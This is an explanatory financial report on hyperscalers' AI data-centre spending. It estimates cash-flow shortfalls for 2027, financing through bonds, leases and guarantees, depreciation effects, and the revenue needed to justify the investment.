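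Local election results may matter more for 2027 than control of Congress, because counties, towns and state regulators make most decisions about land, permits and electricity rates. A refusal rarely reduces how much a hyperscaler wants to build, but it can force the company to start again elsewhere and lose a year or more. The companies are offering to cover more of the costs. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough that its data centres would not raise other customers' bills.

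### The effect on the American economy

The United States spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. But Furman estimated in November that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, to compare actual spending with a continuation of the 2015–2022 trend.

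By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by an amount equal to 1.3% of GDP. But GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a $4 million rack from abroad, statisticians add $4 million to investment and subtract $4 million for imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP.

Furman assumes that the United States imports about 75% of the extra investment. The import share is close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only about 10% for construction. Imports therefore offset about 1 of the 1.3 percentage points. The remaining 0.3 happens to match the model's final result, which also includes the effects of higher incomes and interest rates.

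Share prices rose with the boom, which made households richer and encouraged them to spend. Including this spending, Furman puts the total effect at 0.6% of GDP and estimates that unemployment is 0.3 percentage points lower. Neither figure includes productivity gains from using AI.

If spending stays at the level it is on track to reach at the end of 2026, Furman expects the effect of construction alone to reach about 0.45% of GDP by the end of 2028. If spending instead grows by another 0.5% of GDP each year, the effect would be about 0.7%.

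ICICI's projection probably falls between these two cases. Its $340 billion increase for 2027 is about 1% of American GDP. The increase is closer to 0.6% if we count only AI spending, and only the three-quarters of it that might take place in the United States. That is similar to one year of Furman's growth case, but spending would not have to grow further after 2027 to meet ICICI's minimum.

Furman calls the FRB/US model one of several possible approaches, and trade data suggest the import share could be above 75%, which would make the effect smaller. The model also treats rises and falls almost symmetrically. It implies that if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, well short of a recession.

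## How would the companies pay for it?

Cash from the companies' existing businesses would cover most of the $1.069 trillion that ICICI projects for 2027. The shortfall that year would be $110–230 billion before dividends, by a rough estimate. To cover it, the companies are selling bonds and new shares, renting buildings and guaranteeing other companies' debts.

### Operating cash flow and free cash flow

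Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its operations. Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capital expenditure. A company can use free cash flow to pay dividends, buy back shares, repay debt or build up savings. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to draw on its savings or raise money.

Alphabet's results for July to September 2026, as Rijo reports them, show how a profitable company can run short of cash (in billions of dollars):

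| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net income | 26.5 |
| Add back depreciation | +8.4 |
| Add back pay given to staff as shares | +8.6 |
| Add back losses on shares in other companies | +9.0 |
| Other items (the remainder) | +7.2 |
| Subtract cash tied up in inventory, unpaid bills, taxes and similar items | −17.4 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **42.3** |
| Subtract purchases of property and equipment | −51.4 |
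| **Free cash flow** | **−9.1** |

Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. Alphabet had already paid for the servers, so this quarter's charge lowered its profit without using cash. The $17.4 billion lowered cash flow relative to profit, because much of it is cash that Alphabet has spent or has yet to collect. A year earlier, the same items added $3.8 billion to cash flow.

Some of that $17.4 billion may come back in later quarters. Without it, Alphabet would have had operating cash flow of about $59.7 billion and positive free cash flow of about $8 billion. But even $59.7 billion would not cover the $63–73 billion that Alphabet must spend in the fourth quarter to meet its guidance.

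### How far spending has caught up with cash

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent 41% of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure in 2023 and are projected to spend 92% in 2026, according to a May report by Jefferies, summarised in ANI's *Tech giants ramp up AI spending, but returns remain uncertain*. That would leave them $8 of every $100 their operations bring in, down from $59 in 2023.

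The companies' operating cash flow roughly doubled from 2023 to 2026, while their capital spending more than quadrupled. Jefferies puts capital spending at $700 billion in 2026, or 92% of operating cash flow, which implies operating cash flow of about $760 billion. The same calculation for 2023, using Vanguard's capital spending figure of $154 billion, gives about $375 billion.

The latest results suggest that 92% may be too low. Four of the five companies are now spending more than their operations bring in (in billions of dollars):

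| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | July–September 2026 | Above 39.4 | 39.4 | Positive |
| Oracle | June–August 2026 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 |

Amazon's figures come from its October results (Amazon, 2026). Meta's come from two EconoTimes articles, *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) and *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), and Oracle's come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). For Meta and Oracle, operating cash flow is the sum of the other two figures.

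Amazon's position changed fastest. Its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, according to its February results (Amazon, 2026). Alphabet's free cash flow totaled $19.7 billion over the past four quarters but was negative in the two most recent.

Meta reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed its shares in 2012, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026). Part of the cause may be temporary. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes the shortfall of only $2.1 billion to billions of dollars in legal settlements as well as AI spending.

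Microsoft is the exception. 财联社 reports that its free cash flow is still positive, so its operations must have brought in more cash than the $39.4 billion it paid for property and equipment.

Oracle has the least financial room because it plans to spend about as much on data centres as it collects from all its customers. *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the company expects capital expenditure of $90–95 billion and revenue of at least $90 billion in the fiscal year that ends in May 2027. Vanguard's and ICICI's totals leave $37–50 billion for Oracle in 2026, which looks too low given that the company spent $28.5 billion in three months.

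### The gap in 2027

Jefferies' ratio implies that the four largest companies will bring in about $760 billion in 2026. Adding an assumed $40 billion for Oracle gives $800 billion for all five companies.

The companies' own results give a lower figure. Alphabet's operations brought in about $180 billion over the past four quarters, and Amazon's brought in $168 billion. At the latest quarter's rate, Meta's would bring in about $131 billion a year and Microsoft's at least $158 billion. Adding the same $40 billion for Oracle brings the total to at least $677 billion.

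Oracle's latest quarter is a poor guide to a full year. The company generated $23.1 billion of operating cash flow that quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025, possibly because some customers paid in advance.

The next table subtracts 2027 operating cash flow from ICICI's $1.069 trillion, starting from $700 billion or $800 billion in 2026 (in billions of dollars):

| Growth in operating cash flow in 2027 | Gap if 2026 is 700 | Gap if 2026 is 800 |
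|---|---|---|
| 10% | 299 | 189 |
| 20% | 229 | 109 |
| 30% | 159 | 29 |

Operating cash flow grew 13% at Alphabet in the first nine months of 2026 and 29% at Amazon in the year to September. Growth of 20%, about midway between the two, would leave a gap of $110–230 billion. S&P's forecast implies spending of at least $1.2 trillion, which would widen the gap to at least $240–360 billion.

These totals don't show the differences between the companies, which matter because Microsoft can't use its spare cash to pay for Oracle's data centres. They also leave out payments to shareholders. Microsoft alone returned $10.2 billion through dividends and share buybacks between July and September, according to its *FY27 Q1*.

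### Arete Research's $600 billion gap

In September, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research, a London firm that studies technology shares, gave a larger estimate. He expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $1.8 trillion on capital investment through 2028, about $600 billion more than the cash their underlying businesses would generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*).

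The $1.8 trillion most likely covers 2027 and 2028. If it also covered 2026, when the four companies plan to spend up to $740 billion, only about $530 billion a year would be left for the next two years. That would be a 28% fall, whereas the other forecasters expect a rise. Spread over two years, Arete's figures average $900 billion of spending, $600 billion of cash and a $300 billion gap per year.

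Arete's figure of $600 billion a year in cash is well below the $760 billion that Jefferies' ratio implies for 2026. The word "underlying" may explain the difference. If Arete counts only the older businesses, such as advertising, office software and ordinary cloud computing, AI revenue could fill some of the $600 billion gap, and the companies would have to raise less from investors. If Arete has already counted AI revenue, they would have to raise the full $600 billion.

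### Savings, share buybacks and new shares

Savings are the simplest source of money. In the autumn of 2025 the five companies held about $350 billion in cash and securities they could sell quickly, including roughly $100 billion each at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. That would cover an annual gap of $110–230 billion for one and a half to three years. The money would run out sooner if the companies kept some cash for daily business and emergencies, as they need to.

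Companies can also save cash by cutting share buybacks. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, so each remaining shareholder owns a larger part of the business. Companies can stop buybacks without breaking a contract, and Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter of 2026. But a company that has already stopped its buybacks can't save any more cash this way.

Alphabet now raises money by selling shares. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion this way, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Alphabet doesn't have to repay this money or pay interest on it, but existing shareholders end up owning a smaller percentage of the company.

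Alphabet's cash flow statement for the third quarter shows $12.4 billion from new shares and $28.7 billion from new notes, a kind of bond. The $41.1 billion total was more than four times the $9.1 billion shortfall, so Alphabet was also raising money for later spending.

Meta may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to an EconoTimes report on the company's proxy filing, a document for shareholders who are about to vote.

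### Bonds

Companies can borrow from investors by selling bonds, which pay interest and are repaid on a fixed date. Between January and late July 2026, the hyperscalers sold $194 billion of investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe), more than any other group of borrowers in the American market, according to Jefferies in *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks*. Alphabet's long-term debt was nearly six times as large in September 2026 as a year earlier, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Alphabet财报* (2026).

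Borrowing leaves existing shareholders with the same share of the company, but interest reduces later cash flow. If the five companies borrowed $200 billion a year for four years at 5%, they would owe $40 billion a year in interest by the end of the fourth year. They would also have to repay the $800 billion or replace it with new bonds at whatever interest rate investors then demanded.

A bond's spread is the extra yearly interest that investors demand compared with a US government bond of similar length. Spreads had widened for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta by July, according to Jefferies, and investors were selling AI-related bonds again in October. Published accounts of both episodes give the direction of the change but no figures for the hyperscalers. An extra half a percentage point on $200 billion of bonds would cost $1 billion a year, which is small compared with the companies' profits.

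Smaller companies pay far more to borrow. EconoTimes reported in October that the yield on high-yield bonds of CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had reached 15%. At that rate, CoreWeave would pay $150 million a year in interest on every $1 billion it borrowed. Hyperscalers can usually build more cheaply than these competitors, and some now guarantee the smaller companies' debts.

### Leases

Leasing lets a hyperscaler use a building without paying for it upfront. The developer raises the money to build, and the hyperscaler repays it gradually through rent. Alphabet has signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not yet begun, according to Rijo.

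Free cash flow can make leases look cheaper than they are. Accountants usually record the interest in a finance lease payment as an operating cost and the rest as repayment of a loan. The repayment doesn't reduce operating cash flow, and it reduces free cash flow only if the company chooses to subtract it, as Meta does. A company that bought a building would therefore report lower free cash flow than one that occupied an identical building on a finance lease.

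Operating lease payments reduce operating cash flow only as they fall due. Microsoft's July accounting change, which classified more of its leases as operating leases, lowered its reported capital expenditure but did not reduce its rent.

### Separate companies that hold data centres

Some hyperscalers help to set up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, to own a data centre. The vehicle borrows most of the construction cost, and investors put in the rest. The hyperscaler leases the data centre, and the vehicle uses the rent to pay its lenders. If the hyperscaler doesn't control the vehicle, the vehicle's debt usually stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

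Meta used this method for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana that costs about $27 billion to develop. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta agreed to lease the whole site for an initial four years, with options to extend.

A four-year lease is far too short to repay the cost of a building that should last for decades, so lenders would normally worry that Meta might leave. Meta therefore added a residual-value guarantee for the first 16 years. If it leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to make up the difference, up to a limit.

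### Who bears the loss if demand falls

If a hyperscaler pays for servers with its own cash or ordinary bonds and the servers then sit idle, its shareholders bear the loss first. The company still owes its bondholders the full amount, so bondholders lose money only if the whole company gets into financial trouble.

When a separate vehicle borrows the money, who bears the losses depends on whether the hyperscaler has guaranteed the debt. Suppose a vehicle spends $10 billion on a data centre, with $8 billion from lenders and $2 billion from an investment fund. Demand falls, the hyperscaler lets its lease end, and the data centre sells for $5 billion. The lenders take all $5 billion, so they lose $3 billion and the fund loses its $2 billion. If the hyperscaler had guaranteed the debt, it would pay the lenders the missing $3 billion.

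Alphabet has given $98.5 billion in guarantees to support data centres and power equipment that other companies own, by Rijo's count of its October filing. In some cases Alphabet must pay for a data centre if the tenant stops paying. The guarantees cost little while AI companies are doing well, but they could require large payments in a downturn, when Alphabet's own data centres would probably be earning less too.

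Lenders to smaller cloud companies without such guarantees are more exposed. These lenders include insurers and funds that manage people's savings, so a large loss would spread well beyond the technology industry.

### The $3 trillion of commitments

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The count covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

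Much of this, including electricity and rent under operating leases, isn't capital expenditure. Alphabet, which accounts for about a third of the total, has agreed to $924.4 billion of purchases, which include chips and servers but also electricity and video rights. Some of the chips could go into systems that Alphabet sells to customers, and those count as inventory.

The total also overstates how much the companies must pay soon, because it includes the full value of long contracts. A 30-year lease at $200 million a year adds $6 billion to a simple sum of commitments, but the company pays only $800 million of that from 2027 through 2030.

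The $3 trillion in commitments can't be added to the $4 trillion that ICICI's minimum implies for those four years, because the two totals overlap. A server that Alphabet has already agreed to buy for 2028, for example, belongs in both. The commitments matter more because they reduce the companies' flexibility. Microsoft has said it could slow its processor purchases, but a company that has signed a firm contract must pay, renegotiate or find another buyer.

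### How much more the companies could borrow

J.P. Morgan estimated in August that the hyperscalers could issue about $1.7 trillion more investment-grade debt before investors became more concerned about lending so much to so few companies, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). Insurers and bond funds commonly limit how much they lend to any one borrower. The bank said spreads had widened because investors were pricing in a faster flow of new bonds, and that insurers had not reached their limits.

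That would cover a gap of $230 billion a year for more than seven years, or Arete's $300 billion a year for more than five. But the estimate concerns how much debt investors could hold, not whether the companies could earn enough to repay it. J.P. Morgan earns fees from arranging bond sales, although that doesn't make its estimate wrong.

Jefferies is more worried about the companies' judgement. In May it described the main risk as a "sudden realisation by hyperscalers, or investors, that they have over invested". In July it pointed out that the companies were borrowing to pay for a growing share of the spending, and that investors might look more closely at the customers behind their contracts. Those customers include AI developers that also need to raise money. If one of them failed, a hyperscaler could lose expected revenue and still owe the money it borrowed to serve that customer.

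Mark Habib, who leads S&P Global Ratings' work on digital infrastructure, said at a roundtable on October 19 that the largest hyperscalers may have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). He described cases in which a hyperscaler in effect guarantees a large development or supports a smaller AI company. Some of these obligations may not appear in company disclosures or in the deals that S&P rates, and S&P has no estimate of their size.

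This warning weakens J.P. Morgan's estimate somewhat. An insurer that owns Meta's bonds and also lends to a vehicle with a Meta guarantee is exposed to Meta through both. If investors started to count both against the same limit, they would have less room for new bonds. Without knowing the size of the guarantees, nobody can say how much of the $1.7 trillion would disappear.

In October, S&P nevertheless saw no need to change its ratings. Habib named disappointing profits as the main risk to those ratings. Microsoft's free cash flow is still positive, although S&P forecasts that it will be negative for 2026. The company plans to spend more in the fourth quarter, and S&P may treat leases differently.

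### The autumn share falls and the companies' plans

Investors reacted to the October results mainly according to how much cash each company had left. Alphabet's cloud revenue had doubled, but its shares fell 12.64% on October 29, to $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Slower growth in search advertising also worried investors. Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading the same day, after weak retail sales and heavy cash use, D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Microsoft's shares rose between 2% and 3% after it reported. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a growing financial divide between Microsoft and rivals that depend more on investors' money.

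The falls then spread. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to 24,315 on November 5. That was about 12% below its October record. Investors' worries included financing and the returns on AI spending, according to Reuters. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the PHLX index of chip makers had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq had not recovered by December 4, when it closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua.

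A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling new shares, although it takes no cash from the company. Alphabet could have raised $10 billion by selling about 31 million shares before the October fall, but at $283.82 it would have to sell about 35 million. Bond investors may also demand more interest if they share shareholders' doubts. SBI Funds argued in November that the companies might struggle to sustain their spending at current financing costs if AI revenue came into doubt, as the Indian news agency IANS (2026) reported in *India likely to benefit from slowdown in AI investment cycle*.

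None of the four largest companies cut its spending plans in October for lack of money. Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range to $135 billion, and Alphabet kept its guidance. Amazon kept its $220 billion plan and expects to spend significantly more in 2027. 华尔街见闻 reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company could afford it. Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure to about $170 billion, but blamed late deliveries.

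Alphabet may have given its own figure for 2027. 凤凰网 attributes a capital spending figure above $300 billion to the company, while Gerut writes that spending should rise to $300 billion without making clear whose expectation that is. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, promised more detail with the fourth-quarter results. If the company's operating cash flow grew 20% from its latest twelve-month total, it would reach about $215 billion. Spending $300 billion would then leave a gap of about $85 billion, almost exactly what Alphabet raised from its June share sale.

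All of these statements came before the November falls. The 2027 guidance in the companies' next results will be the first real test of whether lower share prices and wider spreads have changed their plans.

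## How much revenue would the spending have to earn?

By a rough estimate, if the five companies spent $1 trillion a year for five years, the new assets would have to bring in about $1.2 trillion in the fifth year to cover their costs and earn a 12% return. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet now take in about $440 billion a year from cloud computing, and only part of that comes from AI.

### How depreciation builds up

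Depreciation spreads the cost of each purchase over several years, so the yearly charge starts small in a building boom and grows as new purchases add to the charges from earlier ones.

Suppose the companies spend $1 trillion a year, with 60% going to equipment that lasts five years and 40% to buildings and power systems that last 25. Each year's purchases add $120 billion to annual depreciation for the equipment and $16 billion for the rest. After five years of purchases, annual depreciation reaches $680 billion, or $580 billion if the equipment lasts six years.

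The next table also shows a three-year life (depreciation in billions of dollars, with a full year's charge in the year of purchase):

| Year | Equipment lasts three years | Equipment lasts five years | Equipment lasts six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 136 | 116 |
| 2 | 432 | 272 | 232 |
| 3 | 648 | 408 | 348 |
| 4 | 664 | 544 | 464 |
| 5 | 680 | 680 | 580 |
| 6, if spending continues | 696 | 696 | 696 |

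By the sixth year, the yearly depreciation charge no longer depends on the equipment's life. Once the oldest equipment is fully depreciated, each new purchase replaces a charge that has just ended, so the charge settles at $600 billion, the amount the companies spend on equipment each year.

The split between equipment and buildings matters more in the long run. If 75% of the money went to short-lived equipment, as it did at Microsoft in the latest quarter, and that equipment had a five-year life, depreciation in the fifth year would be $800 billion.

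### From depreciation to revenue

Revenue also has to pay for electricity, staff and upkeep, and give investors a return. This table adds those costs for the fifth year, assuming that all the money goes into AI data centres and that equipment lasts five years:

| Cost in the fifth year | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | As above | $680 billion |
| Electricity | 125 gigawatts, at $1.3 billion a year each | $160 billion |
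| Staff, local taxes and maintenance | A round allowance | $40 billion |
| Return to investors, before income tax | 12% of the assets' average remaining value, $2.8 trillion | $340 billion |
| Revenue needed | | About $1.2 trillion |

The 125 gigawatts comes from dividing $5 trillion by $40 billion per gigawatt, and the electricity cost is based on a high price. The companies would need about $880 billion to break even, with no return to investors.

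Depreciating the assets over six years lowers the revenue needed to about $1.15 trillion. Required revenue falls by less than depreciation does, because the assets keep more of their book value and investors expect a return on it.

The estimate is closer to a minimum because it leaves out AI researchers' pay, the cost of selling the service and everything the companies built before the five years began. Some of the $1.2 trillion could come from lower costs or better advertising in the companies' existing businesses.

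### How long the equipment really lasts

The companies choose useful lives themselves, within limits that their auditors accept. In their 2025 accounts they used these figures for servers:

| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Six years | Raised from four in 2023 |
| Amazon | Five years for some, six for the rest | Cut from six for some servers in 2025 |
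| Meta | Five and a half years | Raised from five in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Up to six years | Raised from four in mid-2022 |
| Oracle | Six years | Raised from five in mid-2024 |

In the same month, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of servers' useful lives in opposite directions. Amazon said that AI was speeding up technological change, which is a reason to expect servers to become obsolete sooner.

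Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that most of these lives were too long because Nvidia releases better chips every year or two. He estimated that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because the chips last that long, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still heavily used.

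Nvidia's evidence comes from a period of shortage, when customers can't get enough computing and a company can rent out almost any working chip. The same chip could be worth little once newer ones are plentiful, or if it takes up scarce electrical capacity that a newer chip would use better.

If spending stays level, choosing a longer life for the chips in the accounts only delays the depreciation, but how long they actually stay useful has a lasting effect. Companies spending $600 billion a year on equipment have $3 trillion worth in use if the chips stay useful for five years, but only $1.8 trillion worth if they stay useful for three. With the shorter life, 40% less equipment must earn the same revenue.

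### Bain's $6 trillion a year

The consulting firm Bain & Company estimated in September 2026 that the AI industry will need about $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031 to pay for its data centres. Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion by then. It assumes that capital spending will equal 25% of the industry's revenue, in line with trends among cloud providers (Dina, 2026, *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*). Dividing $1.5 trillion by 25% gives $6 trillion.

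The required revenue depends heavily on that percentage. If capital spending were 35% of revenue, the industry would need $4.3 trillion, and at 50% it would need $3 trillion. Microsoft and Meta both spent around half of their revenue on capital expenditure in the latest quarter. They probably can't sustain that, since Meta's free cash flow is already negative, but the 25% figure assumes a mature industry.

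Using the same method a year earlier, Bain (2025) put the necessary investment at $500 billion a year and the matching revenue at $2 trillion. The revenue requirement has since tripled because expected spending tripled.

Existing kinds of AI product could bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion a year by 2031, by Bain's estimate. That leaves a gap of $4.2 trillion at best and, as Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* points out, $4.8 trillion at worst. Dina lists the amounts for each source:

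| Source of revenue | Annual revenue by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | $200–400 billion |
| Business uses such as software development, marketing and customer service | $1–1.4 trillion |
| Chatbots that carry advertising and replace much of web search | $100–200 billion or more |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $400 billion |
| Robots, simulations and digital models of factories and products | $900 billion |

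These sources add up to at most about $3.3 trillion. The other $2.7 trillion would have to come from products that don't exist yet, and Bain suggests fields such as drug discovery, mental health and new materials. In Bain's report, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, Quinn (2026) argues that higher productivity alone can't justify the investment.

Some of the listed revenue would also replace money the hyperscalers already earn. If people ask a chatbot instead of using Google Search, Alphabet may earn more from chatbot advertising but less from search advertising.

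David Crawford, the report's lead author, said that funding AI infrastructure sustainably would require "adding approximately 1% to the annual global GDP growth rate", according to Business Standard's *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres* (2026). World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so an extra percentage point of growth for five years would add about $6 trillion, and very few technologies have had an effect that large so quickly.

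Bain's $6 trillion is five times the $1.2 trillion estimated above, partly because Bain assumes more spending and partly because it counts different revenue. When a company pays $100 for an AI accounting program, the software's maker might pay $30 to a cloud provider. Bain counts the full $100, while the $1.2 trillion estimate includes only the cloud provider's $30. At $1.5 trillion of spending a year, the data-centre owners would need about $1.8 trillion, or about 30% of Bain's total.

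The match is partly coincidence, since Bain expects spending to reach $1.5 trillion only at the end of the period. But it shows how much the required revenue depends on the owners' share of what customers pay for AI. If they kept half, $3.6 trillion of industry revenue would be enough.

### Gartner's warning about write-downs

Gartner (2026) estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030 if companies keep spending at the current pace. In a write-down, a company lowers the value of an asset in its accounts and records the difference as a loss.

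Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, which would leave them $4.9 trillion short, according to Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*. Gartner doesn't expect the investment to return 12% before the end of 2032.

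The $3.6 trillion is based on the assumption that no more than 30% of AI revenue goes to the owners of the infrastructure. That share may be too low for the hyperscalers, which sell AI products as well as computing. When a customer subscribes to Microsoft's Copilot, Microsoft collects the whole price, although it may have to pay OpenAI for the model.

Gartner's cost figure of $8.5 trillion looks too high for the period it covers. Gartner puts AI capital spending from 2025 through 2030 at $7.5 trillion, and it appears to assume that revenue must repay nearly all of this by the end of 2030. But a data centre that opens in 2030 will have had less than a year to earn anything by then, and its building may last until the 2050s.

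Depreciation gives a fairer comparison. If spending grows steadily after 2026 and the assets last as long as in the five-year example above, depreciation through 2030 would be about $2.9 trillion. A 12% return would add $1.5 trillion and running costs about $0.9 trillion, for a total of $5.3 trillion. The shortfall against $3.6 trillion of revenue would be $1.7 trillion, about a third of Gartner's figure.

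About $4.6 trillion of assets would remain on the books at the end of 2030, and the $3.5 trillion that Gartner considers at risk would be about three-quarters of that. Gartner doesn't predict that companies will write off the full $3.5 trillion. Dhruvaraj reports that the amount at risk rises to more than $4 trillion through 2032.

A return below 12% doesn't by itself cause a write-down. Under American accounting rules, a company writes down an asset only if the total cash it expects from the asset over its remaining life is less than the asset's value in the accounts. If a data centre is in the accounts at $10 billion and the company expects $11 billion from it, the value stays at $10 billion. If the company expects only $8 billion and the data centre would sell for $7 billion, it must record a $3 billion loss. Investors could therefore earn disappointing returns for years without any large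 write-downs.

Bain and Gartner also disagree about revenue. Hong cites a Gartner forecast of $4.4 trillion for AI software, services and consumer products by 2030. This seems to be revenue for that year alone, because 30% of $4.4 trillion is only $1.3 trillion and Gartner expects data-centre owners to get $3.6 trillion over the whole period. The forecast is more than twice what Bain expects existing kinds of product to earn in 2031. Gartner probably counts more things as AI, but if its figure also held under Bain's definition, Bain's gap would shrink to $1.6 trillion.

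### What the companies earn now

The three largest cloud businesses are growing faster than they have for years:

| Business | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | About $31 billion | About 100% |
| Total | About $110 billion | About 55% |

The AWS figures come from Amazon and the Google Cloud figures from Gerut. Microsoft had never published Azure's quarterly revenue before, according to Bishop (2026), *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Microsoft also reports a broader category, Microsoft Cloud, which includes online office software and reached $63.9 billion. Business Today's figure of $126 billion for the three companies' second-quarter cloud revenue seems to use this broader category. By that measure, the third-quarter total was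 about $141 billion.

Jefferies estimated that 85% of the hyperscalers' cloud revenue comes from outside AI, Business Today reported in August. If AI's share was still 15% in the third quarter, AI cloud revenue was about $21 billion for the quarter, or $85 billion a year.

That figure is probably too low. OpenAI alone paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), which would be nearly half of the three companies' AI cloud revenue. OpenAI also rents from Amazon, and Anthropic rents from all three. AI revenue is also hard to separate from other cloud revenue, because a business that uses an AI agent also pays for ordinary processors, storage and databases.

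The companies mostly disclose growth rates for their AI products. Amazon reported that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, through which AWS customers use models from several developers. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Microsoft Copilot customers paying by use rose more than 75% in one quarter. Neither figure can be converted into dollars.

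If the three cloud businesses grew by 40% a year for four years, their revenue would rise from about $440 billion a year to $1.7 trillion by the autumn of 2030. That increase of about $1.25 trillion would support $1 trillion of spending a year, even without Meta and Oracle. At 25% a year, revenue would rise by about $640 billion, roughly half of the increase required to support that spending.

### Revenue under contract

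Remaining performance obligations are contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. If a customer signs up for $100 billion of computing over five years, the whole $100 billion goes into the total at once. If the company delivers $20 billion of service in the first year, it records that amount as revenue and $80 billion remains.

Microsoft's commercial contracts were worth $677 billion at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). 华尔街见闻 reported that AWS had $578 billion in contracts, more than double the year before. At its current rate of sales, AWS would take about three years to earn that much.

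The two totals add up to $1.26 trillion, about the revenue that $1 trillion of annual spending would eventually need each year. Future revenue can be much higher than the signed contracts because many customers pay as they go, or lower if a customer can't pay.

The companies are also customers of one another. Amazon lists Meta and Oracle among those that recently signed AWS agreements. Adding up revenue for all five companies therefore includes AWS's income from Meta, which is also a cost for Meta.

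### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

In January 2026 Microsoft said that about 45% of its $625 billion in commercial contracts, or about $280 billion, came from OpenAI. If OpenAI has signed no large new contract with Microsoft since, its share is now 40% or a little less.

Oracle depended on OpenAI even more. Press reports in 2025 put their contract at about $300 billion, and Oracle's total contract backlog was $523 billion at the end of November 2025. Amazon's first large contract with OpenAI was smaller, at $38 billion over seven years.

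The hyperscalers also own parts of these customers. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and Amazon and Alphabet have both invested in Anthropic. Business Standard notes that critics worry about these dependencies between AI developers and their suppliers. If a hyperscaler invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it all on the hyperscaler's cloud, the hyperscaler's revenue rises by $10 billion, but the money was its own.

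That can explain only a small part of what OpenAI pays Microsoft. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by late 2025, which would cover less than four months of payments at the latest rate. Microsoft's investment in Anthropic would also cover only a small part of Anthropic's purchases under their November 2025 agreement, in which Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing and Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion.

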